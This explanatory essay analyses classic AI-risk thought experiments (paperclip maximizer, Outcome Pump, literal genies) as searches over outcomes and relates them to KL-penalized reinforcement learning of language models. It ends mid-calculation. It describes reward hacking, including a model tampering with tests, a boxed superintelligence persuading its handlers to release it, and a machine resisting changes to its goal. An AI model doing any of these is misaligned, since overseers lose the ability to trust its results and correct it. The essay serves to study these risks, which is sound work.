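# Early AI risk thought experiments and the search over outcomes they assume

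## Four stories and the parts of a search

The best-known early thought experiments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are stories in which a powerful machine or device reaches its goal but causes terrible harm along the way. A machine built to make paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories. A device called the Outcome Pump gets a woman out of a burning building by blowing the building up. A genie grants a wish literally and ruins the person who made it. A superintelligence, a machine that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, sets out to cure cancer and kills everyone who might get it.

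In each of these stories, without any need for a villain, something selects from a huge range of possible futures one that ranks high by a measure that leaves out most of what people care about. This procedure is called search, which means generating candidates, predicting what each leads to, scoring them and choosing by the score. People still use the stories to explain the dangers of AI, but the stories predate the systems now in use, and how closely those systems resemble the searchers in the stories is an open question. The original texts are the place to start, because they differ from the popular retellings in ways that affect the answer.

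### Where the stories come from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), observed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that many old tales assume magic is literal-minded. The sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and cannot make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as consolation money after machinery kills his son. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people who give a task to a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".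 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, quoted that warning in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) and added that in tales where a genie grants three wishes, the last wish is often used to undo the first two.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip machine in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier technology. He argued that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. It seemed to him perfectly possible to have one whose sole goal was something arbitrary, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and which would resist any attempt to alter that goal. Later in the paper he used the example again to show how well-meaning programmers could make a big mistake in designing the goal system and end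 up with a machine that turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities.

Later writers changed the story. The Quanta Magazine version has a superintelligent robot with a seemingly innocuous goal. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020), credits the scenario to "Yudkowsky and Bostrom" and has a human order the machine to make paperclips. In the 2003 paper, nobody gives an order that the machine could misread, and its goal is wrong from the start. According to a wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), making paperclips suits the thought experiment because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal carries little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

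The Outcome Pump comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The reader imagines being in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with their aged mother trapped inside. They have a device containing a tiny time machine, which resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't accept English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and a 3D scanner and specifies that a future ranks higher the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it.

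Yudkowsky opens the same essay by dividing genies into three kinds: those a person can safely ask to do whatever he or she ought to wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those without much power or intelligence. He puts the Pump in the second kind. He wanted to show how much it takes to state what a person wants, and he concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. In a May 2024 note, he objected to readers who took him to be claiming that a superintelligence could not understand human values, and pointed out that the essay's central example is not literally about an AI.

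The cancer story comes from Alexander (2016), *Superintelligence FAQ*, a question-and-answer introduction for lay readers, loosely adapted from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Alexander tells it in reply to a sceptic who asks why a machine that does only what people command would turn hostile. The makers of a superintelligence give it the single goal of curing cancer, and a relatively easy solution is to hack into a nuclear base, launch all the missiles and kill everyone. Russell wrote a variant for his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which Danny Fortson quoted in a newspaper interview with him. Within hours, Russell's system has read all the biomedical literature and hypothesised millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has induced different kinds of tumour in every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Russell was criticising the usual way of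 building AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine works out the best way to achieve it.

### The five parts, on the way to the airport

A search has five parts, and a drive to the airport is enough to show them all.

- Candidates are the options that come up for consideration at all. A navigation program might list three: the motorway, the ring road and the road through town.
- A model predicts what each candidate would lead to. The program has a map and traffic data, from which it predicts journeys of 32, 38 and 45 minutes.
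- A score is the number that ranks the candidates. The program goes by travel time, so that fewer minutes mean a higher score.
- A rule of choice turns scores into a decision. The program always takes the highest score, which makes it a maximizer, and it settles on the motorway.
- Execution carries the decision out. The driver does this part.

Strictly speaking, the search ends once the rule has picked a candidate. Execution is on the list because nobody in the stories comes to harm until something acts. The candidates may be plans (sequences of actions that the searcher can consider and carry out) or outcomes (states of the world or whole courses of events). Taking the motorway is a plan, and reaching the airport after 32 minutes is an outcome.

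If the program can consider every path that a car could physically follow, it picks one that takes 19 minutes by crossing a school playing field and a street market. It still scores routes by travel time, and its predictions may be perfectly accurate. Travel time was a tolerable score only because the road map had already left out the routes that no driver would accept. A heavy penalty for running people over would deal with the market and the playing field, but not with a short cut across somebody's garden. A gentler rule of choice, such as taking the first route under 40 minutes, might select the motorway or the playing field, depending on which came up first. If the program only displays a route, a driver who sees the school gates can brake, but a car that steers itself removes that check.

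An unconstrained search is an idealised search that considers every possible outcome and always picks the one with the highest score. No machine could run one, because there are too many outcomes to consider, but the stories draw on this idea to different degrees.

Wiener's 1960 article describes real machines that searched small sets of options. The simplest type of game-playing machine gives numerical weights to things like mobility and pieces gained or lost, computes a weight for each legal next play, and may then choose the play with the greatest weight. A more advanced machine stopped between games to work out which weights corresponded best to past wins, so no programmer had written down its final scoring rule. After 10 to 20 hours, such a machine could beat its own programmer at checkers. These machines considered only legal moves, so a checkers program could not score the option of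 drugging its opponent. Wiener was more worried about games whose points stand for something outside the game. A machine that had learned from a war game with the wrong rules for victory might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival.

### How much search each text assumes

Bostrom never uses the word "search", but most of the parts are scattered through his paper, often in support of other arguments. He expects a superintelligence to be better than people at understanding "which policies would lead to which results", which amounts to a predictive model. When he argues that a friendly machine would stay friendly, he has it judge its options at each moment by their consequences for its current goals, which supplies both candidates and a score. For execution, he thinks it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could "bring about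 almost any possible outcome". The rule of choice is the least developed part. It rests on the phrase "as many paperclips as possible", but when the machine reappears later in the paper, its top goal is simply to manufacture paperclips, with no maximum. The conversion of the Earth follows easily only if the reader assumes the earlier phrase still applies.

Bostrom states one assumption openly. His argument that a machine would keep its goal applies if a superintelligence has "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". He allows that humans may have no top goal, so the argument need not hold for them. He also recommends building machines with such a structure, since a friendly one could then be relied on to stay friendly. The searcher in the paperclip story is therefore partly a design proposal, and the story needs a further argument before it applies to machines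 built differently.

The paperclip machine vividly illustrates an open-ended goal. In his FAQ, Alexander defines a closed-ended goal as one with a clear endpoint, such as finding the first hundred digits of pi, and an open-ended goal as doing something as much as possible, such as finding as many digits as one can within a year. He imagines a machine that could calculate a trillion digits in that year, or could spend a month trying to get control of a supercomputer two hundred times faster. Success would yield about 183 trillion digits, allowing for the lost month (Alexander rounds to 200 trillion). If failure meant losing only that month, a machine that maximized only the expected number of digits would make the attempt at any chance of success better than about one in two thousand. If failure meant that its owners switched it off at once, the threshold would be about one in 180. A machine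 that only had to find a hundred digits would gain almost nothing by trying. Making paperclips is open-ended like the year of digits, because there is always more matter to convert.

The Outcome Pump has far fewer parts. Yudkowsky repeatedly says that it is not a mind, and it makes no plans or predictions. Events unfold, sensors register how far the mother is from the building, and time either resets or does not. Its candidates are all the courses of events that physics allows, except that the device breaks before granting a wish that is too improbable. Choice and execution are a single step, because the future that isn't reset is the one that happens. Its rule of choice is milder than a maximizer's, because the user sets reset probabilities that only make high-scoring futures more likely. The device can still kill the mother. If the user forbids explosions, she falls out of a second-storey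 window and breaks her neck. The device has no intentions or intelligence, so neither can explain what goes wrong.

Genie stories contain even less about method. In Wiener's summary of Jacobs's story, the monkey's paw delivers £200 and a dead son, with no mention of other ways the money might have come. The wording of the wish is the only test of success, so the stories mainly illustrate the scoring part of a search. Yudkowsky lists some of the outcomes that an adequate score would have to rank when the wish is to get one's mother out of a burning building. It is better for her to come out unhurt than horribly burned. Being escorted out by a fireman is better than being seized by a giant purple monster, which would traumatise her, but the monster is much better than leaving her to the flames. Saving her is worth the family dog's life, but saving both is better. The score would also have to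 settle how much to sacrifice for her if she had a terminal illness and would die in eighteen months anyway. He sees no natural place for the list to stop.

Alexander comes closest to describing a search outright. He reasons that nobody could guide the machine through every step of curing cancer, because anyone who knew every step could do it without the machine. The builders supply the final goal and leave the intermediate actions to the superintelligence, which might begin by learning more about protein folding. Suppose work on protein folding is very likely to cure 50% of cancers, and genetic engineering is moderately likely to cure 90%. To choose between them, the machine needs predictions and a score. Alexander scores strategies on how little cancer remains, how quickly they work and how likely they are to succeed, and nuclear war does better than any medicine on all three.

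That plan is surprising because no oncologist would have put it on the list of candidates. Yudkowsky notices the same thing about rescuers, since a person begged to get a mother out of a burning building would never think of exploding it. Alexander adds that the list of candidates grows with ability. A machine of ordinary human skill would have no better options than becoming a doctor or going into pharmaceutical research, so its decent behaviour at that stage would be weak evidence about what it would do with more power. In Russell's version, the unexpected candidate is a step in the middle of the plan. The system is looking for a medicine, and people might well be glad of the one it found, but the clinical trial is horrific, and a score based only on the end result gives no weight to the steps along the way.

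Real systems may have some of these parts and lack others. A chatbot that produces an answer word by word may never compare one whole answer with another, and a robot may act on trained habit without predicting anything. Judging by the texts, whether a story's lesson still applies to a system that lacks one of the five parts seems to depend on which part is missing. The Pump has no predictive model, and the mother still dies. Bostrom considered a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to act on the world only through a text interface, and thought that it might persuade its handlers to release it, so a lack of means to act might not last. But the human rescuer lacks only the long list of candidates, and because of that the building stays standing, however carelessly the caller words the request.

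## The Outcome Pump as a way of reweighting possible futures

Of the four stories, only the Outcome Pump is described precisely enough to turn into a formula. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* specifies what the user sets, what the sensors register and when time resets. Given the odds of a fire crew arriving and of a gas main exploding, a reader can calculate how likely the device is to get the mother out alive and how likely it is to blow up the building. The same formula appears in the mathematics of training language models, so we can ask how closely those models resemble the Pump.

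### From reset probabilities to odds

The user points the device's sensors at something, such as a coin or the area around a fire. The user then sets what Yudkowsky calls the future function, which gives each outcome x a reset probability r(x) between 0 and 1. Events unfold, and the sensors register the outcome. With probability r(x), the device resets time and events unfold again. This repeats until an outcome occurs without a reset.

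Let P(x) be the baseline distribution, meaning how likely each outcome is before any selection. On a single run, the chance that x happens and survives is P(x)(1 − r(x)). Adding this up over all outcomes gives Z, the chance that a run survives at all. For x to survive on the second run, the first must have ended in a reset, so the chance is (1 − Z) times P(x)(1 − r(x)). On the third run it is (1 − Z)² times the same amount, and so on. The series 1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + … adds up to 1/Z, so the probability that the device ends with x is

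P′(x) = P(x)(1 − r(x)) / Z

Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. In the story, physicists say that a future containing a reset is inconsistent and never happens, so nobody lives through the discarded runs. The formula is the same on their account, because it is also the probability of x given that no reset occurs.

In Yudkowsky's coin example, the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails. A fair coin then lands heads without a reset with probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and tails without a reset with probability 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 0.5, gives 1% heads and 99% tails, which matches the 99-to-1 odds he states.

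His other example is a mysterious machine that spits out money. The reset probability is 99.999999% for a $10 payout and 99.99999% for a $100 payout. The $10 future therefore survives one time in 100 million and the $100 future one time in 10 million, so the device favours $100 only tenfold. If the two payouts were equally likely to begin with, the user gets $100 about 91% of the time. If $100 was a thousand times rarer than $10, the user still gets $10 a hundred times as often as $100. Yudkowsky writes that settings like these yield an outcome that "tends to be as high as possible", which overstates the effect of a tenfold preference. A maximizer would take the $100 however rare it was, while the Pump only makes it more likely, by an amount the user sets.

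Only the ratios between survival probabilities affect the result, because Z cancels any factor common to all of them. Yudkowsky's probabilities are tiny because none can exceed 1, and a user who doesn't know how much the money machine can pay has to leave room for larger payouts. If the pattern in his two figures continues, survival probability is the number of dollars divided by a billion, and the device can't distinguish between payouts of $1 billion or more.

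### The burning building with numbers

Yudkowsky gives no probabilities for the fire, so the ones below are invented. Suppose that without the device the mother stays inside with probability 0.9 (rounded), someone carries her out with probability 0.1, and an explosion throws her clear with probability 0.000001. The weights in the table are relative survival probabilities. Dividing them all by the largest would turn them into settings the device could accept.

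| Course of events | Baseline | Gentle weights | Result | Steep weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother stays inside | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9% | 1 | 0.009% |
| Someone carries her out | 0.1 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Explosion throws her clear | 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 10 billion | 99.0% |

Both the gentle and the steep weights rank the explosion highest, but only the steep ones make it the most likely outcome. Under the gentle weights, baseline probability times weight is 0.9 for staying inside, 100 for the rescue and 0.01 for the explosion. Under the steep weights, the explosion's figure rises to 10,000 and the other two stay the same. If a bad route is N times rarer than a good one, it becomes the more likely of the two when its weight is more than N times as large. The explosion is 100,000 times rarer than the rescue, so its weight has to be more than 100,000 times the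 rescue's.

The essay doesn't specify how fast the reset probability falls with the mother's distance from the building's centre. Suppose the probability of no reset is proportional to distance, and that she is 5 metres from the centre if she stays inside, 30 metres if someone carries her out and 90 metres if the building explodes. On these odds, the rescue is about 33,000 times as likely as the explosion, but the device is nearly useless because she still stays inside about 60% of the time. For the explosion to be the likely outcome, as in the story, the probability of no reset would have to rise much more steeply with distance.

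The odds may be too kind, however. P describes what the physical world is likely to do, whatever the user expects, and there may be no rescuers anywhere near. Suppose the chance that someone carries her out is one in a billion, and the user asks only that she be outside, with no preference for distance. The device then discards every future in which she stays inside and treats all the others alike. The explosion is a thousand times likelier than the rescue, so it happens 99.9% of the time. No steep score is involved, and the harm comes entirely from a baseline in which the good route is the rarer one. Yudkowsky's pessimism about the device is on firmer ground here than in the case where help is already on its way. (Whether the user could word the request so as to exclude explosions is a matter for the genie stories.)

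### Selection pressure, breakdowns and the regret button

Selection pressure is how far choosing by a score moves results away from the baseline, measured in bits. If a result at least as good as the chosen one has baseline probability p, getting it takes log2(1/p) bits. Making a fair coin come up heads takes 1 bit. With the first set of odds, a one-in-ten rescue takes 3.3 bits and a one-in-a-million explosion takes 19.9, about as much as making twenty fair coins all come up heads.

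Because the Pump usually leaves some probability on several outcomes, its selection pressure is the average of log2(P′(x)/P(x)) over all outcomes, weighted by the new probabilities P′. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P′ from P, and it is 3.2 bits for the gentle weights and 19.7 for the steep ones. The rarity of a route and the steepness of a score can both be measured in bits, so they are easy to compare. The explosion is 16.6 bits rarer than the rescue. The gentle weights favour it by only 3.3 bits and the steep weights by 23.3, so only the steep weights make the explosion more likely than the rescue.

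Bits also help explain why the Pump tends to break before it can grant a wish that is too improbable. One natural reading is that a breakdown is another event that can occur during a run, and that it ends the resetting. The gentle setting needs about 99 runs on average and the steep setting about 990,000. A Pump that breaks down once in 10,000 runs would complete the gentle request about 99% of the time, but would break down before completing the steep one about 99% of the time. A Pump that breaks down once in a billion runs would nearly always deliver the explosion.

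The user of the flimsier device is safer because that device can supply only about 13 bits before it fails, while the sturdier one can supply about 30. Yudkowsky mentions other ways to increase the mother's distance from the building, such as detonating a nuclear weapon or, "at higher levels of genie power", flinging her out of the Solar System. The breakdown rate determines whether the device can bring about such futures.

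The Emergency Regret Button works through the same formula. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses the button, so those futures almost never survive. This favours futures in which the user has nothing to regret, but also futures in which the user cannot press the button. If one explosion in a thousand kills or disables the user before they can press it, adding the button to the steep setting cuts the explosion's figure from 10,000 to 10, while the rescue's stays at 100, so the chance of rescue rises from 1% to about 90%.

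This provides about 10 bits of protection. If the user makes the score a thousand times steeper, the probability of the explosion returns to 99%, and in nearly every case the user is also dead or disabled, as happens under the burning beam in the story. Yudkowsky adds that the user can't remember ever pressing the button. This is not evidence that earlier wishes went well, because a history in which the user pressed it would almost certainly have been reset.

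### The same formula in training a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could follow a given input. After first training a model on a large body of text, developers often adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, each response x receives a score R(x), called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model is then a policy, a rule that maps a situation to an action.

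Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π0 is the distribution of responses before this training and π the distribution after it, the goal is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of R(x) under π − β × KL(π, π0)

The number β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given amount of drift, with KL now using natural logarithms. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible policy for this goal is

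π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Pump's formula, with exp(R(x)/β) in place of the survival probability.

The proof starts by rearranging the formula to get R(x) = β(log π*(x) − log π0(x) + log Z). Substituting this for R(x) in the goal cancels the terms with π0 and leaves β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The term β log Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the goal is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, from its starting situation to its last step, which most closely matches the courses of events in Yudkowsky's story.

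Korbak and his co-authors interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. The reward can also be a yes-or-no requirement, such as never producing a curse word. Text that breaks the rule then gets probability zero and all other text keeps its relative odds, just as when the Pump resets until a coin lands heads. The crudest way to get this result is to generate responses until one is acceptable, which is the Pump's procedure.

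In the building example, raising β weakens the tilt. The steep weights of 1, 1,000 and 10 billion correspond to rewards of 0, 6.9 and 23 with β = 1. Doubling β takes the square root of each weight. The probability of the explosion then falls from 99% to 2.4% and that of the rescue rises to 76%, but the stronger penalty leaves the mother inside in the remaining 22% of cases. Lowering β has the opposite effect, and in the limit as β approaches zero, the result is a strict maximizer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the distribution then concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the starting model could produce at all.

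*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that at β = 0, the goal no longer refers to the starting model. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy always produces that response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be a fault even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a useful language model should be able to give varied answers.

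The match with the Pump is limited because a trained model can change the odds only of its own words and actions, whereas the Pump changes the odds of gas leaks, falling beams and anything else its sensors can register. Training also only approximates π*, since an algorithm moves the model towards it in small steps and may stop well short or move in the wrong direction.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses training in rounds, where the result of each round becomes the reference point for the next, so the tilt accumulates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the fact that, if every round reaches its optimum, round i has the same target as a single round with β divided by i. In the burning building, one round with the gentle weights gives a 99% chance of rescue. But each round multiplies the odds of explosion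 relative to rescue by ten, so the two are equally likely after five rounds, and the explosion has a 99% chance after seven. A penalty that seems strong enough in each round can therefore allow any amount of drift over many rounds.

### How strong the penalty is in current training

*How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base model in modern RL?* (2025), a forum post, asks whether limits on divergence from a base model are the reason recent language models rarely behave like Outcome Pumps. Its author's impression is that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre high-scoring solutions and that language models do so much less. The post traces reinforcement learning methods from 1992 to 2024 and finds that they increasingly restrict how much a policy's probabilities may change. Under such a restriction, a model trained to carry grandma out of the front door would not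 usually blow up the building, even if that scored well, unless similar strategies had succeeded for it before.

Most of the methods on that list limit each update relative to the previous policy but don't tie the model to a fixed starting point. The arithmetic of repeated rounds shows how much that matters. The penalty on distance from π0 does tie the model to its starting point, so the argument depends heavily on whether developers still use it.

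Many projects leave out the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce a prominent reasoning model, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among those that got strong results without it. The Skywork-OR1 team dropped the penalty after finding that it held their model so close to the reference that scores on a mathematics competition levelled off. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large gains. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model built largely for coding and agent work, says its developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement".

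Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, describes dropping the penalty as the general direction for models that use tools. He reports that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no penalty and no reference policy. His own group's TMax recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal also set β = 0, after tests in which a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward. The safeguards that have replaced the penalty mostly address a different gap, between the copy of the model that generates the training responses and the copy that the algorithm is updating. GLM-5's developers, for example, discard text on which the two copies disagree too much. This keeps training stable but does not keep the model near its starting point.

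Some recent projects have found the penalty useful. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it, and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained models to write database queries. In a run without the penalty, entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. A run that lowered β from 0.005 to 0.001 and then removed the penalty kept improving for longer. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) is closer to the concern about the Pump. It reports that a β of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking in an image-generating model. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

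These values of β are small. Lambert cites a fixed β of 0.05 in open-instruct, a public training codebase. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy at that setting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million. That is a tilt of about 29 bits, and at β = 0.001 the tilt would be more than 1,400 bits. The penalty adds up over every word of a response, so it can still restrain the wording of long ones, but it seems to be a very weak limit on which answers the model would eventually settle on. Its main use in these projects is probably to keep training from narrowing too early.

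The software also may not do what the formula describes. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined four ways in which programmers add an estimate of the KL divergence to the training calculation. Only one pushes the model, on average, in the direction that the stated goal requires. A popular method built into GRPO, one of the most widely used algorithms, does not, and another exerts no push on average. When they trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, the correct version performed better, and two of the incorrect ones led to instability or collapse. For many published models, then, the reported β is a poor guide to how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point.

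Even without a penalty, a model is still tied to its starting point because it learns from responses it generates itself, so training cannot reward a route the model never tries. Lambert cites research in which a new task had many solutions and reinforcement learning tended to find the ones closest to the original model. GLM-5's training generated 32 responses for each problem, so a one-in-a-million response would turn up for about one problem in 31,000. A long training run can easily include enough problems to find an exploit that rare, and rewarding the exploit makes it more common.

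A commenter on the forum post suspects that the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence, so it keeps the text natural but hardly constrains long-term plans. If so, even under a stronger penalty, a model could still reason its way to blatant reward hacking in fluent prose. The post acknowledges that limiting changes in the probabilities of actions is not the same as limiting changes in the probabilities of outcomes. For example, a few ordinary-looking words can delete a file or alter a test.

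The formula gives this doubt some support. Responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the starting model, whatever β is. On an easy problem, this protects against cheating, because honest solutions are common and cheating is rare. But on a hard problem, the model might find an honest solution once in a million attempts and tamper with the test once in 10,000. If both earn full marks, the best policy at β = 0.05 tampers with the test 99% of the time, even though the penalty is working exactly as intended.

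## Literal-minded genies and the gap between score and understanding

If a device brings about a harmful future because that future scores well, the natural response is to fix the score. The person outside the burning building could forbid explosions, and then forbid whatever goes wrong next. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky argued that this work would not be finished until someone had written down a whole human morality. Many people know only a looser version of the argument, in which a genie is too literal-minded to grasp what its master means. That version conflates several claims, and people arguing about them have misunderstood one another for nearly twenty years.

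### Why every patch leaves another route

When the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window instead. The Pump redistributes the probability of a forbidden route among the remaining routes, in proportion to how likely each already was, so the patch helps only if the good routes were already likely compared with the other bad ones.

Yudkowsky next drafts a longer wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, whose wish for immortality specifies how fast the wisher's body must heal and how many days a year it may be ill. His version identifies the mother as the woman who shares half the user's genes and gave birth to the user, and requires her to be outside the nearest burning building. He then starts a list of exclusions, which he leaves unfinished, that rules out exploding the building, crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has an outside, and waiting for the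 fire to burn out and somebody to carry out her body.

The list of rules never ends because each rule records one of the user's verdicts without the reasoning behind it. The user forbids the explosion after foreseeing that it would kill the mother, but any other way she could die needs its own rule. Yudkowsky compares this to building a calculator by typing in facts one at a time (fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one), which never produces a machine that can add. The wish turns into a table of the user's judgments on every possible course of events.

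Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts matter to how good a rescue is, such as whether she is burned and whether the dog survives. Such a table would have 2²⁰ rows, or about a million, and with thirty facts it would have about a billion. A rule against one combination rules out only one row. A rule requiring her to be alive rules out half the rows, but it treats surviving with terrible burns the same as walking out unhurt.

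The best reply to the first version of Yudkowsky's argument is that a few broad rules could generate the table of judgments, so nobody would have to write it out. He answers that people value many things, and that these do not reduce to happiness or reproductive success. He accepts that the full set of judgments has a finite Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest computer program that would output all of them), but argues that finite does not mean small. He gives no estimate of the length and supports the claim mainly with many examples.

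He also says that one reason people underestimate the problem is that they think only of solutions they would use themselves. Some early biologists, for example, thought that natural selection for small subpopulations would produce animals that held back from breeding. When experimenters enforced that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The selection process has no mind, so this result did not come from misunderstanding an instruction.

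Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe genie is one that shares all the wisher's standards of judgment, and that with such a genie there is no need to make a wish. This conclusion holds for a searcher that can take any path through time, but it is much weaker for one that chooses among three roads to the airport, where travel time is nearly good enough as a score. Yudkowsky allows for this when he sets aside genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. It seems that the more outcomes a search can reach, the more of a person's morality its score has to contain.

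### Three claims that the genie image runs together

A genie that blows up the building might be going wrong in any of three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

- Understanding: the machine cannot work out what the person means.
- Motivation: the machine can work out what the person means, but this has no effect on what it chooses.
- Specification: people cannot put what they mean into a form that the machine can use as its score.

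The last two also occur together in ordinary life. A lawyer who exploits a badly drafted contract usually knows exactly what the other side meant. The other side failed to put that meaning into the contract, and the lawyer had no wish to honor it.

The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it illustrates only the problem of specifying what one wants. Because a folktale genie resembles a person, readers may assume it is stupid or spiteful, and many later objections focus on the supposed stupidity.

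Few of the people who warn about superintelligence ever claimed that it would misunderstand what people want. Bostrom rejected that claim in the 2003 paper that introduced the paperclip machine, four years before Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that people would not always need to define a goal in detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to help work out what they really meant. This would lower the risk that clumsy wording led to outcomes they would regret. If they were unsure how to value an outcome, they could ask it to estimate how they would judge it after thinking for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence.

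Bostrom then warns that being able to hand over many decisions does not excuse carelessness in building the machine, and he calls the choice of its top-level goal "of the utmost importance". On his account, a superintelligence's grasp of human intentions helps people only if they have already given it a reason to use that grasp on their behalf. He adds that even a machine that interpreted a request faithfully might bring about a state of affairs that people now judge desirable but that turns out to be a false utopia, with something essential to human flourishing lost for good.

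### Smiling faces and the order of events

The charge that the scenarios depend on a stupid superintelligence goes back at least to 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined a superintelligence whose motivation was a neural network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. It might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, replied that this assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Loosemore (2014) quotes both sides in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* and thinks Hibbard's reaction quite reasonable.

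Hibbard's reply works against the claim about understanding, but the scenario doesn't depend on that claim. The machine predicts the world with a model and gets its score from a separate trained network. The model can represent the difference between a face and a drawing of a face. But the scoring network's training data included no molecular drawings, so it may classify them as faces, and the machine chooses by the score. In 2011, Yudkowsky complained that his critics were picturing a ghost in the machine that reads over its own code and corrects the programmer's mistakes.

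Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summed up this position in the title of his 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argues that programmers write the first version of the machine, which he calls the seed, when neither they nor it fully understands human values. The seed may improve itself until it understands those values better than any person does, but by then the score is already in place. Programmers might try telling the seed to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to find them, but they would still have to write that instruction in code, with criteria for what counts as the right values, and a mistake in the criteria would lead the machine towards the wrong ones.

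Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argues that Bensinger meant the slogan to describe a machine that pursues exactly the function it was given and doesn't care about the intention behind it. People often take the slogan to mean instead that the machine hears an order, understands it and disobeys. Barnett's reading fits the passages about the seed. It also makes the essay partly an argument about specification, since the failure occurs when someone writes the score.

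### Would a machine this clever be this literal?

Bensinger was replying in part to Richard Loosemore, a researcher then at Wells College in New York State. Loosemore's 2014 paper criticizes scenarios in which a machine with a benevolent goal does something monstrous. In one of them, from a MIRI question-and-answer page, a superintelligence programmed to maximize human happiness finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars.

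Loosemore argues that any capable machine would know its reasoning can go wrong, because many of its concepts are imprecise, its knowledge is open to revision, its probabilities contain errors, and limited computing power forces it to cut its searches short. The scenario works only if the programmers tell the machine that the plan with the jars is such an error and it replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls the assumption behind that reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, meaning that the machine treats any conclusion it has reached as beyond question. He thinks a superintelligence would notice the contradiction between knowing it is fallible and acting as though it were infallible, and would redesign itself to remove it.

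According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a short forum reply to the paper, the scenarios don't require such a doctrine. In this account, Yudkowsky expects the machine to listen to the protests and learn that the programmers now consider their own goal a mistake, but to act no differently.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two positions differ. Suppose a machine can either put people on a drip that floods their brains with dopamine or help them in ordinary ways. If the goal is pleasure, the drip is worth 100 and ordinary help 60. If the goal is for people to live good lives, the drip is worth 0 and ordinary help 80. The machine is 95% confident that its programmers meant good lives.

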